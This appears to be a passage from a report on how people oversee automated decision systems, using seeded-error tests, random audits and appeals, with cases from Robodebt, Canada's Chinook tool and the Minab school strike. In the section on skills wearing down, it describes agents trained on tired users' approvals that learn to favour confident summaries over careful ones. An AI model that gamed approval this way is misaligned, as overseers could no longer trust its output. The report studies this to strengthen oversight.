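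In an invented test, the benefits manager makes copies of 60 closed claims, changes the names and puts one error in the software's output for each. Over three weeks, ten officials each receive two of these a week among their normal files. The system blocks any payment or letter, so the test can't affect a real claimant. The officials correct or query 21 of the 60 errors before signing:

21 / 60 = 35%, with a 95% interval of about 24% to 48%

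| Seeded error | Number seeded | Number caught |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong income from data matching | 15 | 9 |
| Invented fact in the summary | 15 | 7 |
| Wrong rule cited in the draft letter | 15 | 3 |
| Important fact missing from the summary | 15 | 2 |
| Total | 60 | 21 |

If real errors are about as hard to spot as the seeded ones, officials would let through roughly 65 of every 100, or between 52 and 76 allowing for chance. The rates in individual rows are less certain than the total. Officials caught two of 15 omissions, so the true catch rate for omissions could be from 4 to 38 per cent, though it is probably lower than the rate for wrong incomes. Real errors may also be subtler than those a tester invents. The tester could reduce this problem by copying errors from successful appeals.

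A catch rate is hard to interpret without a false alarm rate, so the manager should also send round 60 copies with no error. If officials query six of these, or 10 per cent, they can tell wrong outputs from right ones to some extent. If they query 21, they are querying right outputs as often as wrong ones, and the 35 per cent catch rate reflects only a general habit of querying.

The seeded errors should push decisions both ways, towards wrongful refusals and wrongful payments. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) compared two designs for decision software in an experiment with 290 people. One gave recommendations, while the other was built around hypotheses for the user to assess. People performed equally well with both, but those who got recommendations needed less evidence before deciding and made a different mix of errors. Experts were as susceptible as novices.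 An office that looked only at overall accuracy would miss a similar shift from wrongful payments to wrongful refusals.

Testing some officials without the software is also worthwhile, because people leave things out too. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, six of the 50 AI drafts omitted something. Six doctors had written notes by hand for the same patients, and 21 of those 36 notes omitted the same item as the AI draft. The researchers took this as a sign that the items weren't very important. At the benefits office, a similar comparison would show whether the summary tool omits more facts than a hurried official does.

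#### What a seeded test leaves out

The result covers only the components that someone thought to seed with errors. The invented test has no row for the sorting rule, because officials never see how it chose the queue and so couldn't catch its errors. It also has none for the drafting assistant in the word processor, because the manager doesn't know about it. If the assistant starts inserting a wrong deadline for appeals, the 35 per cent doesn't show how many officials would notice. A high score could even do harm by reassuring the manager about the whole decision system.

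The manager can test some components they don't know about by including an easily missed fact in a claim at the start of the process. For example, a tester submits a test claim through the web form, with clear evidence of rent arrears on page 31, and checks whether the final decision takes account of it. If it doesn't, a system or a person lost the fact, and the manager can trace the claim to find out where. The manager doesn't need a list of components to do this, but the test covers only the kinds of claim the tester thinks of and the route each test claim takes.

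The manager needs testing as well. An analyst could alter last month's figures as if one component had failed, then ask the manager whether anything looks wrong. If the failure is as small as the one in the earlier example, even a careful manager could miss it in a sample of 200. More training would not help in that case, and the manager should ask for a better breakdown of the figures.

Tests with planted errors can harm the staff who take them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend such tests but warn that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers may use the data to judge performance. Officials who fear a bad score may query every decision, which would raise the catch rate but delay every claimant. The office could tell officials that tests take place, give each official their own results, and show managers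 only the totals.

The same method could show whether a label helps officials catch omissions, which the experiments with labels left open. The office would seed the same omissions in two sets of summaries and add a sentence to one set: "A program wrote this summary and may have left out important facts." It would need about 170 seeded summaries in each set to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement from 35 to 50 per cent in the share of omissions caught. That is too many for ten officials in three weeks, but several cities that use the same tool could share the work.

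### How overseeing agents can wear down skills

A test result also goes out of date, because supervisors' abilities change as well as the software. Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising AI agents weakens the abilities it requires. An agent produces plans, tool calls and results faster than anyone can read them, and keeps asking for permission to continue. The supervisor gets tired and starts approving without looking closely. The supervisor also does less of the underlying work, so their skill fades, and newcomers may never acquire it. As a result, the person who has to step in when the agent makes a serious mistake is out of practice.

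In the benefits office, officials who once read payslips all day might now only approve the income agent's corrections. After a year, some may no longer notice when the agent records a weekly wage on a payslip as a monthly one.

Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a possible feedback loop. If developers train an agent on its users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training may favour confident summaries over careful ones. The evidence for fading skills is stronger than the evidence for this loop, but much of what the paper cites on agents specifically is early research or developers' accounts of their own experience, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

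Mitchell and colleagues argue that people won't necessarily adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for the user to assess, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. This is only partly convincing for a benefits office, where most decisions can wait until the official has had a break. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that better explanations and logs help but can't cure fatigue, and that better-trained AI won't soon make oversight unnecessary, partly because that training often relies on the judgement of the same tired users.

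Their remedies include enforced breaks, moving staff between tasks, and regular work without AI. The benefits manager can also use unaided work to test the normal process. If each of the ten officials decides two randomly chosen claims a week entirely from the original documents, the manager can compare the results with what the normal process produced. This takes about 40 hours a month in total and yields 80 independent checks. That is too few to reveal a small fault, but the checks keep officials in practice and cover every component, including any that the manager hasn't found. Asking officials for a provisional view on other claims may also help preserve their skills, as Schlicker and colleagues suggest, though it didn't help participants in their study catch errors.

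### Why officials need someone to tell

Even a skilled overseer may be unable to recognise a fault alone. Schlicker and colleagues think that hospitals and developers may be better placed to detect malfunctions than a doctor treating patients under time pressure, because they can see patterns across many cases. Hospitals and developers still need to hear what front-line staff have noticed, and Gaube and colleagues suggest that a compliance officer might monitor whether staff and developers are communicating.

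Suppose ten officials each find one summary in March that leaves out rent arrears, and each corrects the decision without reporting it. Each has done the job well but has seen only one error, and because the decisions came out right, the monthly sheet shows nothing unusual. The fault stays in the summary tool, much as the sensor fault stayed in the Lion Air aircraft after its crew left the runaway stabiliser out of the log. If the decision form included the question "Did you correct anything the software gave you?" and the answers went to one person, that person would have ten reports of the same fault by the end of the month.

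## What review after the fact can and cannot find

Some errors will get past every official, however well trained and tested. Once the claimant has a refusal letter, any correction depends on after-the-fact review, meaning any check made after a decision takes effect. Reviews differ in who can start them, what the reviewer sees and what the reviewer can change.

| Review | Who starts it | What the reviewer usually sees | What the reviewer can change |
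|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal | The person who lost | One file, the reasons for the decision and any new evidence | That decision |
| Sample audit | The manager or an outside auditor | Many files, and the case logs if the office kept them | Little directly, unless the manager who ordered the audit acts on it |
| Inquiry | A government, parliament or ombudsman | Internal documents and witnesses from the whole organisation | Usually nothing directly, because it ends in recommendations |
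| Court review | The person who lost, usually with a lawyer | The official record and the reasons | That decision, and sometimes a whole practice that the court finds unlawful |

The benefits manager can order an audit at any time but has to wait for claimants to appeal. The people who appeal are not a random sample of those the office wrongly refused.

### How 800 errors lead to 24 corrections

In an invented example, the office refuses 10,000 claims in a year, and 800 of the refusals are wrong. Five per cent of the wrongly refused people appeal, and 60 per cent of their appeals succeed:

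800 × 0.05 × 0.60 = 24

Appeals therefore correct 3 per cent of the errors. Of the other 776 wrong refusals, 760 stand because nobody appealed and 16 because the appeal failed.

The manager sees 24 lost appeals from 10,000 refusals, or 0.24 per cent, but 800 of the refusals, or 8 per cent, were wrong. The manager cannot work out the number of wrong refusals from the number of lost appeals, because an office with only 400 wrong refusals would also lose 24 appeals if 10 per cent of those people appealed and 60 per cent of them won. Lost appeals could also rise because of an improvement, for example if enclosing the summary with each refusal letter helped more claimants notice what it left out.

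The assumed success rate may be too high. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), a report by the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub on American public benefits, finds that claimants often have no lawyer and get a vague or contradictory notice, which may take several office visits or hours on the telephone to clarify. The officer who hears the appeal often defers to the software. Sometimes the officer has no other basis for a decision, because the software's score has replaced the criteria that people used before.

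Suppose 12 reviewers handle the 24 successful appeals, two each. One finds that the official overlooked rent arrears, another a second tenant. Each reviewer corrects the decision and records "evidence overlooked", which suggests that the official was careless. But if every file has a case log, the manager can count how many of the 24 claims each component handled. Suppose one summary tool handled 1,500 of the 10,000 refusals, or 15 per cent, and 11 of the 24 successful appeals. If the tool made no difference, about 3.6 of the 24 would be expected to have gone through it (24 × 0.15), and the chance of 11 or more would be about 1 in 3,000.

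The tool might be getting the longest files, on which any reader makes more mistakes. So before switching the tool off, the manager should take perhaps 50 of the 1,500 refused cases and decide them again from the original documents.

The log can't include a component that nobody has found, such as the drafting assistant in the word processor. The manager could still group the 24 appeals by decision date, file length and type of claimant. If most were against decisions made after 1 March, something probably changed around then, and the manager knows which claims to trace.

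### What no appeal will show

Claimants have little reason to appeal when they are paid too much. If the summary tool leaves out a claimant's second income as often as it leaves out rent arrears, appeals will reveal only the missing arrears. A manager who relied on appeals to fix the tool might raise payments without making the summaries more accurate.

People whom a system never selects don't appeal, because they have no decision to appeal against. The Dutch benefits model left low-scoring applications out of manual review, so nobody complained about mistakes it had missed in them. Other systems harm the people they leave out. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban mention software that identifies people who probably qualify for a benefit they haven't applied for, so that the agency can contact them. Someone the software overlooks isn't contacted and has no reason to suspect that others were.

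Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, describes the same problem at social networks. Software picks out suspect posts, removes some immediately and sends others to human moderators. Even careful moderators can't make up for the harmful posts that the software never flagged. Clyde concludes that human review can't solve the problems of automated decisions. This argument is persuasive for reviewers who see only what the software sends them, but less so for reviewers who can choose their own cases.

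The outcomes of refusals are even harder to observe. A bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. If the bank judges its scoring program by the loans it made, it may find that few borrowers defaulted even if the program wrongly turned away thousands of reliable people. The benefits office is better placed because most of its decisions apply a rule to facts, and a checker can redo them from the documents. But if officials stop a claim because of a high error score and nobody establishes whether the claim contained an error, the score never gets tested.

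### How random checks fill part of the gap

The manager can partly repair this by checking cases that the system did not choose. In another invented example, a program picks 1,000 of 10,000 paid claims for review, and officials find mistakes in 300 of them. A hit rate of 30 per cent looks respectable, and without further checks it is all that the manager would know. The manager then takes 300 claims at random from the 9,000 that the program passed over, and officials find mistakes in 12:

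12 / 300 = 4%, and 4% of 9,000 = 360

The program therefore found 300 mistakes and probably missed about 360, so it probably caught fewer than half. The 95 per cent interval for the missed mistakes runs from about 210 to 620, which is wide but much better than no estimate. The method works even if the manager doesn't know how the program chooses, as long as they can get a list of every claim.

A random check also helps when the supplier retrains the program. If the new version is trained only on the 1,000 claims that officials reviewed, it will learn nothing about the kinds of mistake the old one missed.

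For predictions, the equivalent is to ignore the prediction in a few randomly chosen cases. A bank could lend to one in every hundred applicants who score just below its threshold and see how many repay. It would lose some money and treat two people with the same score differently. A prison service could not reasonably release high-risk prisoners at random to find out whether the score was right.

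Random checks have other limits. They miss people who never reached the list, like the 60 who gave up on the web form because it wouldn't accept a photograph. They can easily miss a small fault among thousands of unaffected cases, as in the earlier example of the failed component. They also burden people who have given no cause for suspicion with a review, though random selection spreads that burden evenly, which the Dutch model did not.

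### How Robodebt survived the rulings against it

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that reviewers can identify a faulty automated step and still fail to stop it. The Department of Human Services developed the scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits going back to the 2010–11 financial year. Software compared the income people had reported while on benefits with their annual income in tax office records. The department relied on "income averaging", often treating the annual figure as if people had earned it evenly over the year.

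An invented example shows how this creates a debt. A student claims benefits for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year, earns nothing and correctly reports no income. The student then stops claiming and earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the remaining 13. The benefit in this example falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$300 a fortnight.

Averaged income = 13 × 2,000 / 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight

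Apparent overpayment = 13 × 0.5 × (1,000 − 300) = A$4,550

The student owes nothing, but the software calculates a debt of A$4,550 because it has moved half of the wages into months without work. There would be little or no such error for someone with steady wages all year. An expert who wrote a report for the later inquiry explains in an Austaxpolicy article that averaging suited few people with irregular hours, and students least of all, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

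People could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which was independent of the department. In the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Bill Shorten, a minister in the later government that set up the inquiry, said the tribunal had issued a series of rulings from 2016 that questioned the legal basis for averaging. One ruling in 2017 found that the department could not legally enforce such debts. The tribunal didn't need to inspect any software to reach this view, because it only had to ask what evidence the department had of the person's income in each fortnight, and an annual total doesn't show that.

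The rulings changed little beyond the individual cases. The inquiry found, in passages quoted by The Canberra Times, that DHS "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions" and went on averaging. DHS could have appealed to the tribunal's second tier, where the cases would have become public, but it never did. Other people with the same kind of debt therefore had little chance of learning that someone had already won. The senior official who ran the department's internal reviews admitted to never having read the 2017 ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

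The Robodebt scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government continued it until November 2019, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful that year. By then the government had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, The New Daily (2023) reported, an average of about A$2,000 each. The government settled for A$1.2 billion in 2020.

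The tribunal had named the cause these appeals shared, so they did not look unrelated, and a better case log would have added little. The department had no duty to act on a ruling beyond the case in front of it. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) therefore recommends that the agency identify tribunal cases that raise significant legal or policy issues and bring them to senior officials. It also recommends publishing important first-tier rulings, opening the rules and algorithms to independent experts, and considering a body that can audit automated decisions. The Australian Government accepted these recommendations, at least in principle.

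The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, did not stop the scheme either. The Royal Commission wants departments to have a legal duty to help with the Ombudsman's investigations. Without that duty, an outside reviewer who depends on the department for documents may see only what the department chooses to provide.

### What Canadian courts could see of Chinook

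Canada's Chinook tool raises a different problem, because part of what the officer saw no longer exists when a court reviews the decision. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) developed Chinook in 2018 to handle growing numbers of applications for temporary visas and permits. The tool is built in Microsoft Excel and displays information from the department's main case system, such as age and marital status, in columns. A separate module offers ready-made reasons for refusal, which the officer can adapt.

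Neither Robodebt nor Chinook depended on machine learning. Robodebt applied fixed rules that stayed in place until a person changed them, according to a Royal Commission passage quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. In *CIMM* (2024), a briefing for a parliamentary committee, IRCC maintains that Chinook uses no AI or decision-making algorithms and neither makes nor recommends decisions. It says officers review what applicants submit, decide and give the reasons. A sample study in December 2020 found that Chinook made processing 18 to 30 per cent more efficient. The department attributes this partly to less waiting for slow computer systems and denies that reviews became less thorough, but the efficiency gain doesn't show whether they did.

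*Mehrara v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2024), a Federal Court of Canada decision, gives the most detailed account of the records. Fatemah Mehrara, an Iranian with a degree in chemical engineering, wanted to study management in Canada so she could run a production business. An officer refused her a study permit, partly because the officer didn't see how the course fitted her career. According to the file, the officer had used Chinook.

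Mehrara's lawyers asked for three kinds of Chinook material:

| Material | What it contains | Why the court did not require it |
|---|---|---|
| Working notes | An officer's temporary reminders, which a user manual compares to a "post-it note" | The officer's final reasons replace them |
| Risk indicators | Warnings about trends or particular concerns | The main case system recorded none for Mehrara |
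| Spreadsheet | The notes, indicators and application details together | Everything except the working notes is also in the main system |

The department deleted this material every day. It says that Chinook stores no data in order to avoid creating another database of personal information, which is a reasonable aim, but the deletion also removed evidence. Mehrara's lawyers didn't ask for an order to produce the material, because they thought none of it was left.

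The court could still examine the application, the officer's final reasons, sworn statements about how Chinook works and a transcript of the officer's cross-examination. That was enough for Mehrara to win, because she had explained in detail why she needed the course and the officer's reasons didn't address her explanation. Justice Battista set the refusal aside and sent the application to a different officer, but didn't bar that officer from using Chinook.

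The lawyers failed to show that Chinook had influenced the decision. They estimated that the officer had too little time to read the file, but they relied on their own assumptions and the government disputed the estimate. A record of which documents the officer opened, and for how long, would have been better evidence. The court also kept the usual presumption that officers have considered all the evidence, since an applicant can rebut it by pointing to something important that the officer's reasons do not address.

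This works well when the reasons are poor. An officer with better ready-made wording might write coherent reasons without having read the study plan, and a court would have more trouble noticing. Karas and Asadi (2026), in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, make a similar distinction among the earlier cases. Applicants who objected to Chinook in general, as in *Haghshenas* and *Raja*, failed on that argument because they couldn't connect it to a particular error. In *Safarian*, the court set aside a refusal made up largely of standard phrases because it was illogical. In *Khosravi*, the judge warned that a decision may be unreasonable if the tool gives the officer a truncated view of the application.

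Risk indicators could make the problem worse. According to evidence in *Mehrara*, another tool scans applications for patterns that its algorithms have drawn from past cases with bad outcomes. Its findings can lead to new indicators in Chinook, though the evidence described human checks in between. The officer testified that she didn't know what the risk indicators were. None appeared in Mehrara's file, so the court didn't have to decide what would follow if one had. But Justice Battista warned that daily deletion "may not reflect best practice", particularly in cases with risk indicators.

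### The unresolved role of AI in the Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, a US missile attack hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. Frankel's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026) describes it as the deadliest reported strike of the war. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission concluded that at least 156 people were killed, most of them children, and that the United States had aimed a Tomahawk missile at the school. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) gives the mission's figure as 157 and describes its legal finding more cautiously than the YAC News headline does, as grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

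Much less is certain about the software. The US military uses Maven to detect and identify objects in images and video and to direct analysts to unusual activity, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report from GAO, Congress's auditors. EconoTimes writes that Bloomberg reported Maven had recommended the school site as a target. Citing officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review, Bloomberg also reported that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI had contributed to the strike. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises that account, but its headline goes too far because overreliance on AI was one of four reported factors.

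Palantir, which supplies Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026). David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision.

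These statements could all be true together. A person may have approved the target after Maven recommended it from old images, with Claude doing something minor or nothing at all. Maven's influence on the decision depends little on who gave the final approval and more on whether analysts working without it would have noticed the school. The strike might have happened anyway if they would have relied on the same old images, but reliance on Maven made a large difference if they would have spent hours checking the site and found newer ones. To find out, an investigator would need the date of each image, Maven's output, and a record of what the analysts opened before they approved the target.

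The Pentagon may have such records, but it had still not published its findings on 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026). Investigators began work in March and interviewed service members, according to *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* (The Jerusalem Post, citing CNN). *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded the results in July. In October, Bloomberg reported that the review had been nearly finished for months and would not be released until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, according to *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026).

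Amodei's answer also shows that the maker of a component may know less about a case than the company using the component does. An outside reviewer may find that the maker lacks the records and the user won't release them.

### When later review works

Later review is most useful when the harm can still be reversed. The benefits office can pay a wrongly refused claimant the missing rent support, but it can't undo an eviction. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban list ruined credit, worse health and preventable deaths among the harms from faulty benefits software. An office can keep some harms reversible for longer. The Royal Commission recommends that Australia's benefits agency generally refrain from recovering a debt while the person disputes it. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban suggest that agencies consider deciding in the applicant's favour when they can't supervise a system quickly enough to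 avoid delays. Some ineligible people would receive money, so this approach suits a small weekly payment better than a large grant.

The evidence must also survive until the review. The office should keep the case log, the version of each tool and the claimant's original documents at least until the last date for an appeal or court case. Robodebt shows why claimants shouldn't have to keep the evidence themselves. Someone asked in 2016 about wages from 2010 might no longer have had the payslips, and the employer might no longer have existed.

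Reviewers need to be independent of both the office and the supplier. A hearing officer who simply accepts the score delays the outcome without checking the original decision. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban want senior staff to have access to technical experts who don't work for the supplier. Independence alone was not enough in Australia, where the department carried on after the tribunal disagreed with it.

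When a review finds an error, the agency therefore has to correct the system as well as the case. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban give the example of software that regularly underestimates how much home care people with cerebral palsy need. Caseworkers could correct each award by hand, but someone with more authority should correct the software. If caseworkers suddenly overrule the software less often, senior staff should find out why, because the software may have improved or the caseworkers may have stopped checking. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban also want agencies to tell people who may have been affected by an error, including those who never complained.

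Their advice draws on earlier research, their own experience of challenging such systems and a workshop with officials, advocates and benefit recipients. They acknowledge that there is little research on which kinds of oversight work in benefits offices, so an office that follows the advice should measure the results.

In the invented example, changing the system would mean repairing the summary tool and reopening all 1,500 refusals that went through it. If people appealed and won at the same rate whichever tools handled their claims, that group includes about 370 of the 800 wrong refusals (800 × 11/24), of which appeals corrected 11. Rereading all 1,500 files at half an hour each would take 750 hours, or about two hours for each wrong refusal found.
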